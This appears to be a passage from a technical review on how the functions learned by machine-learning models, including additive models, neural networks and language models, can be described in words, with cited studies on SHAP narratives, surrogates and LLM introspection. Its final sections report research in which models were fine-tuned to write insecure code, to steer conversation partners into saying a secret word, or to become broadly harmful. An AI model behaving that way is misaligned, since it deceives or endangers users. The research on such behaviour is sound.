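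Schulz, Quiroga and Gershman (2020), in *Communicating Compositional Patterns*, tested how well people can convey shapes in words. They generated 20 curves by combining straight lines, smooth curves and repeating waves, with three of the kernels that Lloyd and colleagues used. They generated another 20 with a kernel that is about equally flexible but has no such building blocks. They matched the two sets on statistical measures of shape so that one wasn't more irregular than the other.

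Thirty-one people saw six curves each, for ten seconds at a time, and described them from memory in as many words as they liked. Another 49 people received only the descriptions and redrew the curves by placing dots on an empty canvas. Finally, 104 people compared the drawings with the originals and rated the match from 0 to 100.

When curves were built from familiar parts, the redrawn versions were closer to the originals by about a third of a standard deviation, and their average rating was 40, against 33 for other curves. The descriptions of the two kinds were about equally long, so the same number of words conveyed more about the familiar kind. People tended to describe the familiar kind with words like "mountain", "valley" and "repeat", and the other kind with words like "starts", "top" and "bottom", which read more like drawing instructions.

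The advantage is real but modest, and an average rating of 40 out of 100 is not high. Typical descriptions may do even worse, because the researchers used only those from the seven best describers, as rated by two judges who agreed only moderately. Memory doesn't seem to explain the difference. In a separate experiment, 51 people redrew the curves straight after seeing them. After the researchers allowed for how memorable each curve was, how well it fitted the model of familiar parts still predicted how well it survived description.

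The experiment also tested shape rather than exact values. A drawing with the right number of peaks could get a good rating even if every peak was too low, but a description of a medical model has to get the heights right too.

Smoothness alone may simplify calculations more than it helps people. Schulz and colleagues report that, in their earlier work, people were worse at remembering smooth curves and noticing changes in them when the curves weren't made of familiar parts. The ability to see such parts develops early. In *Intuitions of mathematical curves in young children’s drawings*, kindergarteners and first graders continued curves such as a wave whose swings grow over time, and nearly half of the children combined the patterns in their drawings.

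### Easy to read, hard to describe

Much of the evidence on simple curves comes from people looking at plots, and a curve that is easy to read in a plot isn't always easy to describe. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) looked for a measure of a curve's appearance that predicts how much mental effort people think the curve takes to read. They fitted three kinds of additive model to 20 real datasets and selected 144 of the resulting plots, with labels and context removed. Fifty-seven people who had passed a short test on reading line charts rated the effort from 1 to 9.

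The number of turning points predicted the ratings best. It explained 73.2% of the variation in the plots' average ratings, and 86.4% after a logarithmic transformation. The resulting formula is

predicted effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of turning points)

Going from one turning point to two adds 0.56 to the predicted effort, while going from eleven to twelve adds 0.11. The number of stretches between reversals measures nearly the same thing and did almost as well (85.7%). The formula would predict one person's rating less well, because averaging over at least twelve raters per plot removes most of the disagreement between people.

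The effort of reading a plot levels off as the number of wiggles grows, because a viewer can take in a long run of them as noise. A faithful description usually can't treat wiggles as noise if they are larger than the tolerance. A regular wave can be described in very few words even though it has many turning points.

| Curve | Turning points | Predicted effort | What a description needs at a tolerance of 0.1 |
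|---|---|---|---|
| Toy age curve | 0 | 1.7 | two points |
| Irregular curve that only rises, by 2 in total | 0 | 1.7 | up to nine points between the ends |
| Regular wave with 25 cycles | 50 | 7.1 | one sentence with the period, height and starting point |
| Irregular curve with 50 large swings | 50 | 7.1 | at least 50 points |

Kruschel and colleagues measured only how much effort people said a single plot took. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, measured reading time and memory for whole sets of charts. They counted a curve's "visual chunks", the stretches between turning points, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. To find out how long a chunk takes to read, they had 305 people study charts of a house-price model that used 4, 8 or 12 features. The participants knew they would have to answer questions from memory.

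People took longer when there were more charts. The paper concludes that more complex curves also take longer, but its regression doesn't support this. With the number of charts held constant, extra chunks went with slightly shorter reading times. The paper gets a positive figure per chunk only by assuming a fixed number of chunks per chart, so that figure largely reflects the number of charts. The study is better evidence for using few features than for using curves with few turning points.

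In the main study, 398 people each saw one of three explanations of a 12-feature model of house prices. The linear model had a bar for each feature, and the full additive model had a grid of curves. COGAM kept a few smoothed curves and used bars for the other features it included. People read the bars and the mixture faster than the grid and reproduced them more accurately from memory. One participant wrote that some charts in the grid "didn't seem much different from random noise".

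The order changed when people could see the charts again and had to work out how much the price would change if a feature moved from one value to another. The full set of curves now led to the most accurate answers and the bars to the least accurate. With a bar, people had to multiply a slope by a difference, while with a curve they could read off two heights. This suggests that a written description may be more useful if it gives "+0.4 at 60 and +0.8 at 70" rather than "0.04 per year", although nobody in the study read a description. Only about a fifth of the 1,858 people who began the main study passed its chart-reading test, so most readers would probably find any of these explanations harder than those who passed did.

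### The length of the formula

The length of a model's formula is a poor measure of simplicity. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* gives the example of stretching a piece of aluminum and measuring the stress. At 20 °C, the stress rises in a straight line until the metal begins to deform permanently, then rises further to a maximum, and then falls until the metal breaks. Most people could sketch the curve from that description. But when the paper fit a similar curve, measured at 300 °C, using symbolic regression, a formula with 4 symbols reached an R² of only 0.16. It took 18 symbols to reach 0.97, and that formula has one cosine inside another, which doesn't correspond to anything that happens to the metal.

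Mayrhuber and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between formula length and the detail needed for a faithful description, which supports the same conclusion. Length accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the level of detail (0.28 squared). The true correlation may be stronger, because the formulas were all short and chance affected the level of detail. Within the dataset that was hardest to describe, the correlation was 0.43.

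### Making models simpler during training

A developer can impose most of these properties while fitting the model. To make curves smoother, Abdul and colleagues chose the curves that minimize

Σ (y − prediction)² + λ Σ ∫ f″(t)² dt

The first term measures how badly the model fits the data, and the second measures how much its curves bend. A larger λ gives straighter curves and usually a worse fit. The researchers also removed features that carried little information about the outcome and replaced nearly straight curves with lines. The remaining curves then bent more to make up for the lost accuracy, so the researchers had to raise the minimum λ as they went along. Simplifying one part of a model can therefore make another part harder to describe.

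The loss in accuracy from simplifying depended on the data. For Boston house prices and wine quality, some of the mixed models were about as accurate as the full additive model and about as easy to read as the linear one. For concrete strength, each gain in simplicity reduced accuracy somewhat. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear model was already slightly more accurate than the additive one, so using curves there had little benefit.

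Monotonicity is easy to guarantee if a curve consists of straight pieces. *Physically Constrained Federated Additive Models for O-RAN SLA-Risk Prediction* (2026), which predicts when a mobile network will break its service commitments, uses 16 fixed knots for each such curve. The increase from one knot to the next is log(1 + e^θ), which is positive for any θ, so training can adjust θ freely without making the curve fall. Because the pieces are straight, an exact description of any curve the model can learn needs only the values at the 16 knots.

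*ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) offers a wider choice. Its additive model builds each curve from cubic pieces, and the developer can require the curve to have no jumps or corners, to be monotone, or to bend in only one direction. To prevent jumps, the software measures each new piece from the point where it begins, so that the piece adds nothing there. To keep a curve monotone, it allows only changes that don't reverse the slope. By the researchers' count, only two of twelve other additive models, one of them the explainable boosting machine, let a developer require monotonicity, and none lets the developer control the direction of bending. They tested the model on 11 datasets and describe the loss of accuracy from constraints as modest.

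They also point out that descriptions of models with three or more possible outcomes can mislead. Such a model gives each outcome a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If age raises the score for pneumonia but raises the score for heart failure faster, the probability of pneumonia can fall with age even though its score rises. A description based on the pneumonia score alone, such as "the older the patient, the more likely pneumonia", would then be wrong about the model's prediction. Salvadé and Hillel avoid this by letting a feature affect only one outcome's score.

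Developers don't have to choose the degree of simplicity in advance. The model in *Exploring the Balance between Interpretability and Performance* (Mariotti, Alonso and Gatt, 2023) can start from a trained explainable boosting machine and move towards simpler curves under penalties that the user selects. Across 56 datasets, none of the 12 competing models had both better average accuracy and better average interpretability, though this result depends on how the researchers scored interpretability.

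*The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (Kriuk, 2026) proves that requiring a curve to be monotone never reduces accuracy by more than removing the feature would. A flat curve counts as monotone, so a model that ignores the feature already meets the requirement, and the best monotone model must be at least as accurate. The same argument covers curves that have at most one turning point, bend in only one direction, or have a limited slope. The proof compares the best possible models of each kind, so with imperfect training, the loss in accuracy can slightly exceed this limit.

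Kriuk tested this on 26,681 wildfires, using a model that predicts severity from location and weather. The measure of accuracy was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the three severity levels equally. Making the effects of four weather features monotone lowered macro-F1 by 0.018, while removing those features lowered it by 0.043. Kriuk estimates that the experiment can't reliably detect differences below 0.022, so the constraint may not have reduced accuracy. Without constraints, small changes in the weather moved the prediction in the unexpected direction almost half the time, so an accurate description would have had to include many places where a feature's effect reverses.

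A small drop in score can be misleading, however. Latitude and longitude alone gave 93% of the full model's score, so the weather added little. In another comparison, the same constraints lowered the score by 0.047 when the model included the coordinates and by 0.347 when it didn't. With the coordinates included, the constraints simplify the sentences about the weather, but much of what the model has learned may be in the effects of location, which remain as complicated as before.

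Zhang and colleagues warn that strong assumptions of this kind can also harm a model where the data contain sharp jumps. For example, if doctors start a treatment at a fixed blood-pressure reading, the true risk may drop suddenly at that reading. A model restricted to smooth curves would spread the drop over a range of readings, and someone reading a perfectly faithful description of that model would conclude that risk declines gradually.

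## How is a model described when its function cannot be read off?

A developer can constrain a model to be smooth or monotonic only while fitting it. Many models already in use are neural networks or combinations of hundreds of decision trees, which contain no separate curve for each input, such as age, for software to print or a language model to read. People describe such a model by putting attributions for single predictions into sentences, by describing a simpler model fitted to imitate it, or by having a language model experiment on it.

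### Putting attributions into sentences

SHAP takes the difference between one patient's prediction and a reference prediction and divides it among the features. Suppose the toy readmission model had an interaction that adds another 0.6 log-odds for patients aged 75 or older with a blood pressure of at least 160. The reference is a patient aged 50 with a blood pressure of 120.

| Age | Blood pressure | Log-odds |
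|---|---|---|
| 50 | 120 | −2.2 |
| 80 | 120 | −1.0 |
| 50 | 170 | −1.2 |
| 80 | 170 | +0.6 |

Changing the age from 50 to 80 adds 1.2 if the blood pressure is still 120, but 1.8 if it is already 170. SHAP averages over the orders in which the two features can be changed, so age gets 1.5. Blood pressure gets 1.3, the average of 1.0 and 1.6. Together they make 2.8, the difference between the model's outputs for the two patients. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, give the general rule that each feature gets its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Here the interaction is 0.6, so each feature gets 0.3 from it.

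Software often averages over many patients instead of using a single reference patient. It can fill in a missing value from all patients, or only from patients who resemble this one in the features already known. The second method can give credit to a feature the model never uses. For example, if the model uses age but not the number of prescriptions, and older patients have more prescriptions, the number of prescriptions gets part of the credit for age. "Her many prescriptions raised the predicted risk" would then describe the attribution correctly but not the model.

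*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to turn SHAP values into text. Its Narrator component receives a short list of the largest values, such as +16,382.07 for a house's living area of 2,090 square feet, and writes that the living space increases the predicted price by about $16,400. The Narrator can also imitate the style of a few sample texts supplied by the user. Because the language model does no analysis of its own, it has fewer opportunities to introduce errors, as Zytek explains in MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*.

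A second component, the Grader, compares the text with the SHAP values. It scores accuracy, completeness and resemblance to the samples, while a word count gives the conciseness score. If a text scores too low, the software can show the ordinary chart instead. In a test on 50 narratives that people had labeled, the Grader's accuracy ratings matched the labels for 48, including 15 of the 16 inaccurate ones. But the researchers had tuned its instructions on the same 50 narratives until it agreed with at least 95% of the labels, so it may do worse on new ones.

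Matching the desired style reduced accuracy. Without samples, the basic prompt got a perfect accuracy score, but the texts were long and didn't match the style. One handwritten sample lowered the score to 82% of the maximum, and five lowered it to 78%. Adding samples that the Grader had approved seemed to raise it to 95%, but the paper's scores for individual datasets under those settings average only about 80%, so it is unclear whether the approved samples helped.

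Some of the low scores came from a dataset of PDF files, some of which contained malware. For this dataset, the Grader marked every narrative in one of the two styles as inaccurate. The sample texts used words such as "large", and Zytek and colleagues suggest that the Grader gave low scores because it had no information about usual file sizes. The Narrator had none either, so it had no basis for choosing such words, and one of the sample texts calls a 7 KB file large. The spine-clinic templates of Berman and colleagues avoid this problem because software compares each value with the average patient's before choosing a phrase.

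Before large language models were widely available, researchers had to train smaller language models for this task. In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei asked eight computer scientists to describe charts of attributions. Of the 700 texts collected, 469 passed a check for accuracy and completeness. The researchers then fine-tuned two language models, BART and T5, on texts that had passed. They replaced the feature names with shuffled placeholders such as F4 so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about a familiar dataset.

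The researchers checked eight versions of BART on 30 cases each. Depending on the version, 25–42% of the sentences contained an error or made no sense. The best version made mistakes in 9% of its sentences about the predicted class and 14% of those about the most important features, but in 53% of those about groups of unnamed features, such as "all the remaining features". To write such a sentence correctly, a model has to work out which features are left and check the sign of each. When a case had many features, some weren't in the input. Current language models should make far fewer of these mistakes, but such a phrase is still risky because a single exception makes it false.

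### Why these sentences don't add up to the function

Even perfect narratives of single predictions can give a reader the wrong idea of the function. In the example with the interaction, the narrative for the 80-year-old with a reading of 170 is "Age added 1.5 and blood pressure added 1.3." For an 80-year-old with a reading of 120, it is "Age added 1.2." Both are correct, but neither explains why the same age adds more for the first patient.

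A reader of the first narrative would probably expect the log-odds to fall by 1.3 if the patient's blood pressure were 120, which would lower the predicted risk from 65% to 33%. They actually fall by 1.6, which lowers the risk to 27%. The reader cannot notice the mistake, because a model without interactions could produce the same narrative. Enouen and Liu prove more generally that SHAP values can fully determine which of a set of possible models is the true one only if none of those models contains interactions.

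Collecting many narratives doesn't solve the problem. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) turned SHAP values for a neural network that predicts loan scores into curves, by averaging them over all loans with the same value of a feature. Each loan's own SHAP values add up to the network's prediction, so predictions made from them were about as accurate as the network's, with a typical error of 1.99. Predictions from the averaged curves had a typical error of 5.10, because averaging removes the differences between loans in how the same feature value affects the prediction.

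### Describing a surrogate instead

Tan and colleagues got better curves by fitting an additive surrogate directly. They ran the network on its training cases, recorded its outputs, and fitted an additive model to these outputs instead of the true outcomes. The fitted curves h minimize

(1/T) Σ (F(x) − h0 − h1(x1) − … − hp(xp))²

Here F(x) is the network's score for a case, in log-odds if it predicts yes or no, and the sum runs over the T cases. On the loan data, the surrogate's typical error was 2.34, compared with 5.10 for the averaged SHAP curves.

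This method requires no access to the network's internals, and any of the methods for additive models can then put the curves into words. But errors can enter both when the surrogate is fitted to the network and when its curves are described. If the words are within 0.1 log-odds of the surrogate and the surrogate is within 0.3 of the network, the words can differ from the network by up to 0.4.

To check that the curves reflect the network, the researchers added 1 to the number of bicycle rentals whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, then trained a new network on the changed data. The surrogate's humidity curve then had a bump of the right size in that range.

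A surrogate can also expose a fault in a network. In a network trained on credit data, the prediction should have fallen as more months passed since an applicant last opened an account, but the surrogate's curve rose. When Tan and colleagues varied this feature directly in the applicants' records, the network's prediction rose with it for 70% of them, which confirmed the fault. The description "The more months have passed, the higher the prediction" would still be wrong for many of the other 30%.

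The gap between surrogate and network varied a lot. For a pneumonia network, the gap was typically 0.35 log-odds, more than three times a tolerance of 0.1. For bicycle rentals, the network's typical error on new data was 0.38 and the surrogate's was 0.98, so the curves left out much of what the network had learned.

### An interaction that a surrogate misses

Suppose a model predicts readmission from a patient's age group and whether the patient takes a certain drug. Taking the drug lowers the predicted log-odds by 0.8 for patients under 65 and raises them by 0.8 for older patients. Half of all patients are 65 or older, and half of each age group takes the drug.

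| Patient | Model | Best additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65, no drug | −2.2 (10%) | −2.6 (7%) |
| Under 65, drug | −3.0 (5%) | −2.6 (7%) |
| 65 or older, no drug | −2.2 (10%) | −1.8 (14%) |
| 65 or older, drug | −1.4 (20%) | −1.8 (14%) |

An additive model can give the drug only one effect, and the best choice is the average of −0.8 and +0.8, which is 0. It can also give age only one effect. Older patients average −1.8 and younger ones −2.6, so being 65 or older adds 0.8.

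A perfect description of this surrogate would be "Older patients have a higher predicted risk, and the drug makes no difference." That description is badly wrong about the original model, in which the drug changes the prediction for everyone who takes it and age makes no difference to patients who don't. The surrogate's prediction differs from the original model's by 0.4 log-odds for every patient.

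The surrogate also depends on which patients it was fitted to. If 90% of patients were 65 or older, the surrogate would show the drug *raising* the log-odds by 0.64, although the model hadn't changed.

Tan and colleagues saw the same thing in an experiment with a known formula. They added the term x1·x2, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. For any value of x2, this term averages zero, so the surrogate's curve for x2 did not change. After they added this term and two other interactions, the typical gap between network and surrogate grew from about 0.07 to 0.35. A reader could tell from the larger gap, but not from the x2 curve, that the surrogate was missing something.

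### A poor fit as a warning

An additive surrogate misses the same interactions that SHAP splits among features. Enouen and Liu therefore suggest a simple check, which is to train an additive model on the same data as the black box, or on its predictions. If the additive model can't match the black box, the SHAP values also warrant caution.

| Task | Measure | Additive model, no interactions | Additive model, some interactions | Neural network |
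|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle rentals | error as a share of the variation | 17.4% | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| Tree species on a plot of land | accuracy | 72.4% | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Bird species in photographs | accuracy | 33.2% | 46.8% | 65.0% |

In the bicycle data, the hour of the day matters differently on workdays and days off. A model with a few interactions captures this and can replace the network. For the bird photographs, the additive models treated small patches as features. Even the version that used nine patches together was far less accurate than the network, so an explanation that assigns credit to each patch separately must leave out much of how the network recognizes birds.

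A surrogate can be as accurate as the model it approximates and still give different outputs, so comparing outputs is a safer check than comparing only accuracy. In Tan and colleagues' study, the surrogate separated pneumonia patients who died from those who survived as well as the network did, but its log-odds typically differed from the network's by 0.35.

Correlated features cause another problem. In the tree data, alpine soils occur only at high altitudes, so altitude and soil carry some of the same information. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP can fail to separate the effects of such features even when an additive model fits perfectly. Failing the check isn't conclusive either, because someone may have trained the additive model badly.

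### Letting a language model experiment

A language model can also choose inputs, observe the outputs, guess what the function does and test the guess. This method does not assume that the function is additive. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for measuring how well the method works, with more than 2,000 functions whose true descriptions are known. Some compute with numbers, and some edit text, for example by reversing a word. Others detect a topic such as road transport, or return a fact such as a country's capital.

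To make the task more realistic, the researchers added random noise to some numerical functions, built some by combining two simpler functions, and made 15% behave differently on part of their range. The language model can call the function any number of times before it writes a description. For numbers and text, it also writes code that imitates the function.

| Hidden function | What the test checks | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
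|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | code | 12% | 33% |
| Text editing | code | 13% | 23% |
| Text editing | description | 66% | 82% |
| Topic detection | description | 39% | 56% |
| Facts | description | 37% | 78% |

Overall, GPT-4 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The two rows for text editing show how much the score depends on the test. Code had to reproduce the function's output exactly. For a description, another language model used it to pick the function's real behavior from three examples. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and a vague description could do well.

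The test for numerical functions was also lenient in places. Code passed if its average squared error was less than a tenth of the average squared output. One function stays at 9.7, drops steeply around x = 5.7, and then stays at 0.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got outputs of 8.05 at 5 and 3.81 at 6, but it then wrote that the drop lies between −6 and 0. At x = 1 its code is off by 9, the full height of the drop. The code still passes because it is right almost everywhere else, so the ratio works out to about 0.04.

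GPT-4 also tended to miss small regions where a function behaved differently. The smallest were 5 units wide in a range of 256. A language model would need about 51 evenly spaced queries to be sure of finding a region that small. It would need about 2,600 if there were two features and the region was 5 units wide in each, and more than 130,000 with three.

For topic detection, GPT-4 usually began with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function that responds only to spiders or to The New York Times. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave it ten starting words, two of them related to the topic, its success rate rose from 56% to 89%.

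### Better experiments and harder tests

Choosing its own queries seems to help a language model infer a function, beyond giving it better data. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o random examples of a hidden function's behavior. GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten examples, while a statistical method kept learning from up to 100. GPT-4o did better when it could choose further inputs itself, but it did worse when the researchers just gave it those same inputs and outputs.

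For the version without queries, 17 of the 20 failures examined on short programs came from guesses that were too complicated. On equations, 16 of 20 came from ignoring some of the data, which is also what GPT-4 did when it misplaced the drop.

Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, asked language models to find equations with three to five variables. GPT-4o and older open models rarely succeeded without guidance. They did better with guidance that included advice to change one variable at a time. However, the guided version also told them whether each guess was correct and let them try again, so the advice may not explain all of the improvement.

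Changing one variable at a time can also hide an interaction. In the drug example, a language model might start with a patient under 65 who doesn't take the drug. Changing only the age has no effect, and adding only the drug lowers the log-odds by 0.8. These results suggest that age doesn't matter and the drug is protective, which would give an older patient taking the drug a risk of 5% instead of 20%. The language model has to change both variables at once to detect the interaction.

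Newer benchmarks also make it harder to pass with a vague description or a list of remembered answers. Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, limit the length of the explanation and measure how well another language model can use it to predict new results. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) tests predictions only on inputs that the language model hasn't tried. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) applies a similar idea to the models being described, scoring each fitted model by whether a language model can answer numerical questions about it.

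Descriptions of real neural networks are harder to judge because nobody has the true answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that experiments on parts of language models and compared its explanations with those of human experts on six tasks. The agent seemed competitive, but the researchers conclude that matching an expert's explanation is a limited test, because the expert may have missed something and a language model may have been trained on the published answer.

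*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, given to current models that are much stronger than GPT-4. Agents experiment on a hidden computer circuit and then build a replacement, which must give the right output at every step of every test. The 18 circuits have between 3,700 and 648,000 components, and their outputs can depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Without being told what the circuit was for, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 20 of 54 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 21. A medical model with a few dozen features and no memory of earlier patients should be much easier to explore, but someone would still have to describe in words what a correct replacement does.

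## Can language models describe the functions they have learned?

The agents that rebuilt hidden circuits had to experiment on them from outside. A language model that describes its own behavior may have an advantage, because the computation behind its answers happens inside it. But its description doesn't have to draw on that computation. Suppose a language model reads a patient's record, predicts readmission, and writes that it based the prediction mainly on the patient's age and high blood pressure. It could have written this because medical texts often list both as risk factors, even if its prediction depended on the number of recent admissions.

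*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model's explanations of its own predictions are unlikely to reflect real introspection. The model generates an explanation the same way it generates a prediction, without access to information about how it made the prediction. Asking for an explanation may also change the prediction.

Researchers have to rule out easier sources, such as the prompt and general knowledge, to show that a description draws on the model's own computation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this condition privileged access and show that a test can easily fail to meet it. In an earlier experiment, a Llama model predicted labels that researchers had computed from its internal states. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input text predicted such labels just as well. When the labels were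 unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model did little better than it would have by always guessing the more common label.

They also argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent its states as its own. A model can give a faithful description without doing this, so privileged access is the more relevant condition here.

### Defining a function learned from examples

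Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran a test in which the model could not get the answer from the prompt or from general knowledge. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model further) on 19 simple functions of whole numbers, such as x + 14. Each function had a random six-letter name, such as "rkadzu", and none of the training examples defined it. A typical example was a few lines of Python that applied one function to one number, followed by the result. For the function that divides by 3 and rounds down, the input might be 19 and the result 6.

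The researchers then asked the model what each named function computes. For the function above, a correct answer is `lambda x: x // 3`, which is Python for "divide x by 3 and round down". The prompt contained no inputs or results, and the model couldn't query the function, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions at least some of the time. It defined x − 1 correctly in about 65% of attempts, while guessing at random among the 19 definitions would succeed in about 5%. But it showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, which is the right kind of function with the wrong constant. It also struggled with functions that multiply by one number and add another, such as 3x + 2. In a separate run it could define x + 883, so large constants weren't the obstacle. The researchers have no firm explanation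 for the difference between x − 1 and x + 5, and warn that results for individual functions are noisy.

When asked for the rule, a model could also have remembered some training examples and worked it out then. The researchers consider this unlikely because GPT-3.5 did worse when they put up to 200 examples in the prompt, without letting it reason step by step, than it did after fine-tuning.

A model that can compute a function can't always describe it. In another task, each set of examples came from one of two functions, with no name to show which. The models learned to produce the right mixture of outputs almost perfectly, but they did poorly, though better than chance, at picking the two functions from a list of five.

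A description can match the training data or the function the model learned, and the two differed in a task with simulated coins. After training on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, the models predicted heads with a probability above 90%. A faithful description of the learned function would give a figure above 90%, but the test counted answers near 80% as correct, so it measured knowledge of the training data. When the researchers rescored the answers against the models' own probabilities, GPT-3.5's written estimates looked worse and GPT-4's looked better.

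### How training on outputs can produce a description

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why examples of a function's outputs could teach a model to define it. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, by training a small set of added weights called an adapter. The adapter often changed the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, in nearly the same way on every input, by adding a vector that pointed in one fixed direction. For the function 3x + 2, they also trained such a vector directly. When they added it wherever the function's name appeared, the model could define the function.

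They hypothesize that the model already has an internal representation of the concept, which it uses both to calculate and to write about it, so fine-tuning only has to connect the new name to this representation. If so, the ability may depend on the function being familiar. A model trained on the toy age curve might not describe it equally well, because there is no ready-made concept of a line that starts rising at 50 and stops at 80.

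The results fit the hypothesis imperfectly, since repeated training runs produced quite different vectors for the same function. The model often defined 3x + 2 correctly with an adapter in a single early layer, but almost never with adapters in every layer. So two models trained on the same examples can differ in whether they can describe what they learned.

### Reporting tendencies

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, asked models about broader tendencies. They fine-tuned models on choices in which the preferred option was always the risky one but was never labeled as risky. In an example given by Lindsey (2026) in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, one of these models was asked "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" and answered "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports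 that models fine-tuned on insecure code could also state that the code they write is insecure.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments on open models with very small adapters. The models described themselves correctly in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about insecure code. In a third setting, the models had learned to steer the other person in a conversation into saying a secret word. They answered questions about that word correctly 66% of the time when it was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

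Many of these questions are easy. "Do you write secure or insecure code?" has two possible answers, and a correct one is about as informative as "Age raises the predicted risk of readmission in later life". However, the answers were specific to the training. When the researchers took the vector that made a model report taking risks and applied it to the questions about code, only 18–22% of the answers described the code as insecure.

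A model might describe its behavior correctly without observing its own choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself risk-seeking. The same training would then cause both the behavior and the description, and the two would stop matching if later training changed only one of them.

Language models can sometimes describe the functions they have learned. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that fine-tuning had made harmful. These models described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions shifted back after further training corrected the behavior. The effect was clear for models fine-tuned on trivia but weaker and less consistent for models fine-tuned on code.

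*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing its constraints when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The paper concludes that the failure is specific to listing constraints on request, because other self-reports by the model were more accurate than a classifier that read its internal states. A model may answer correctly when a question already names the tendency, but someone trying to describe an unfamiliar model doesn't know which tendency to ask about.

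### Reporting the weights in a sum

Plunkett and colleagues tested descriptions with numbers in them. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. He picks the option with the larger value of

w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + w4·x4 + w5·x5

Each x is an attribute on a standard scale, and each w is a random weight between −100 and +100. The model is additive and every shape function is a straight line, so five numbers describe it completely.

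The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. This comparison avoids the problem in the coin task because it checks the models' reports against what they learned rather than what the examples were meant to teach.

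| Correlation with the weights behind the model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences that did not come from fine-tuning.

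This is some of the best evidence that a language model can describe a function it has learned. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the model could not have used common sense to guess the weights. But the descriptions were rough. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for only 29% of the variation in the real ones, and 0.74 means 55%. Errors in estimating the real weights probably make these figures somewhat too low. Predictions of close choices based on such reports would often be wrong.

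### Training models to describe themselves

Training on correct descriptions helps, but the model may be learning facts about its behavior that any other model could learn. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by training different models on the same examples of one model's behavior. The model that had produced the behavior predicted it better than the others. When the researchers changed its behavior, its predictions changed too.

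Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied the same comparison to explanations that researchers can check by experiment. In one task, they gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "Hint: A" at the end, to see whether the hint changed its answer. They then trained models to predict the outcome. In a second task, the models predicted what would happen if the researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations with those from a different prompt.

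| Model that predicts Qwen3-8B's behavior | Effect of the hint, fully correct | Effect of replaced activations, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task | 58% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 9% | 5% |

Untrained Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that the hint would change its answer, although the hint did change it in about half of them. Its unprompted explanations presumably wouldn't mention hints either.

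Qwen, the trained model, may have an advantage over Llama because it can partly work out what it would answer without the hint, which Llama can't do as accurately. Singh and colleagues note that such self-simulation could also account for the results in *Looking Inward*. Self-simulation gives correct answers about particular cases but doesn't produce a general rule.

In a third task, the models described what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76 out of 100, and two close relatives, Llama-3-8B and a version trained to follow instructions, scored 77. A model with similar internals therefore seems able to describe these features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B can.

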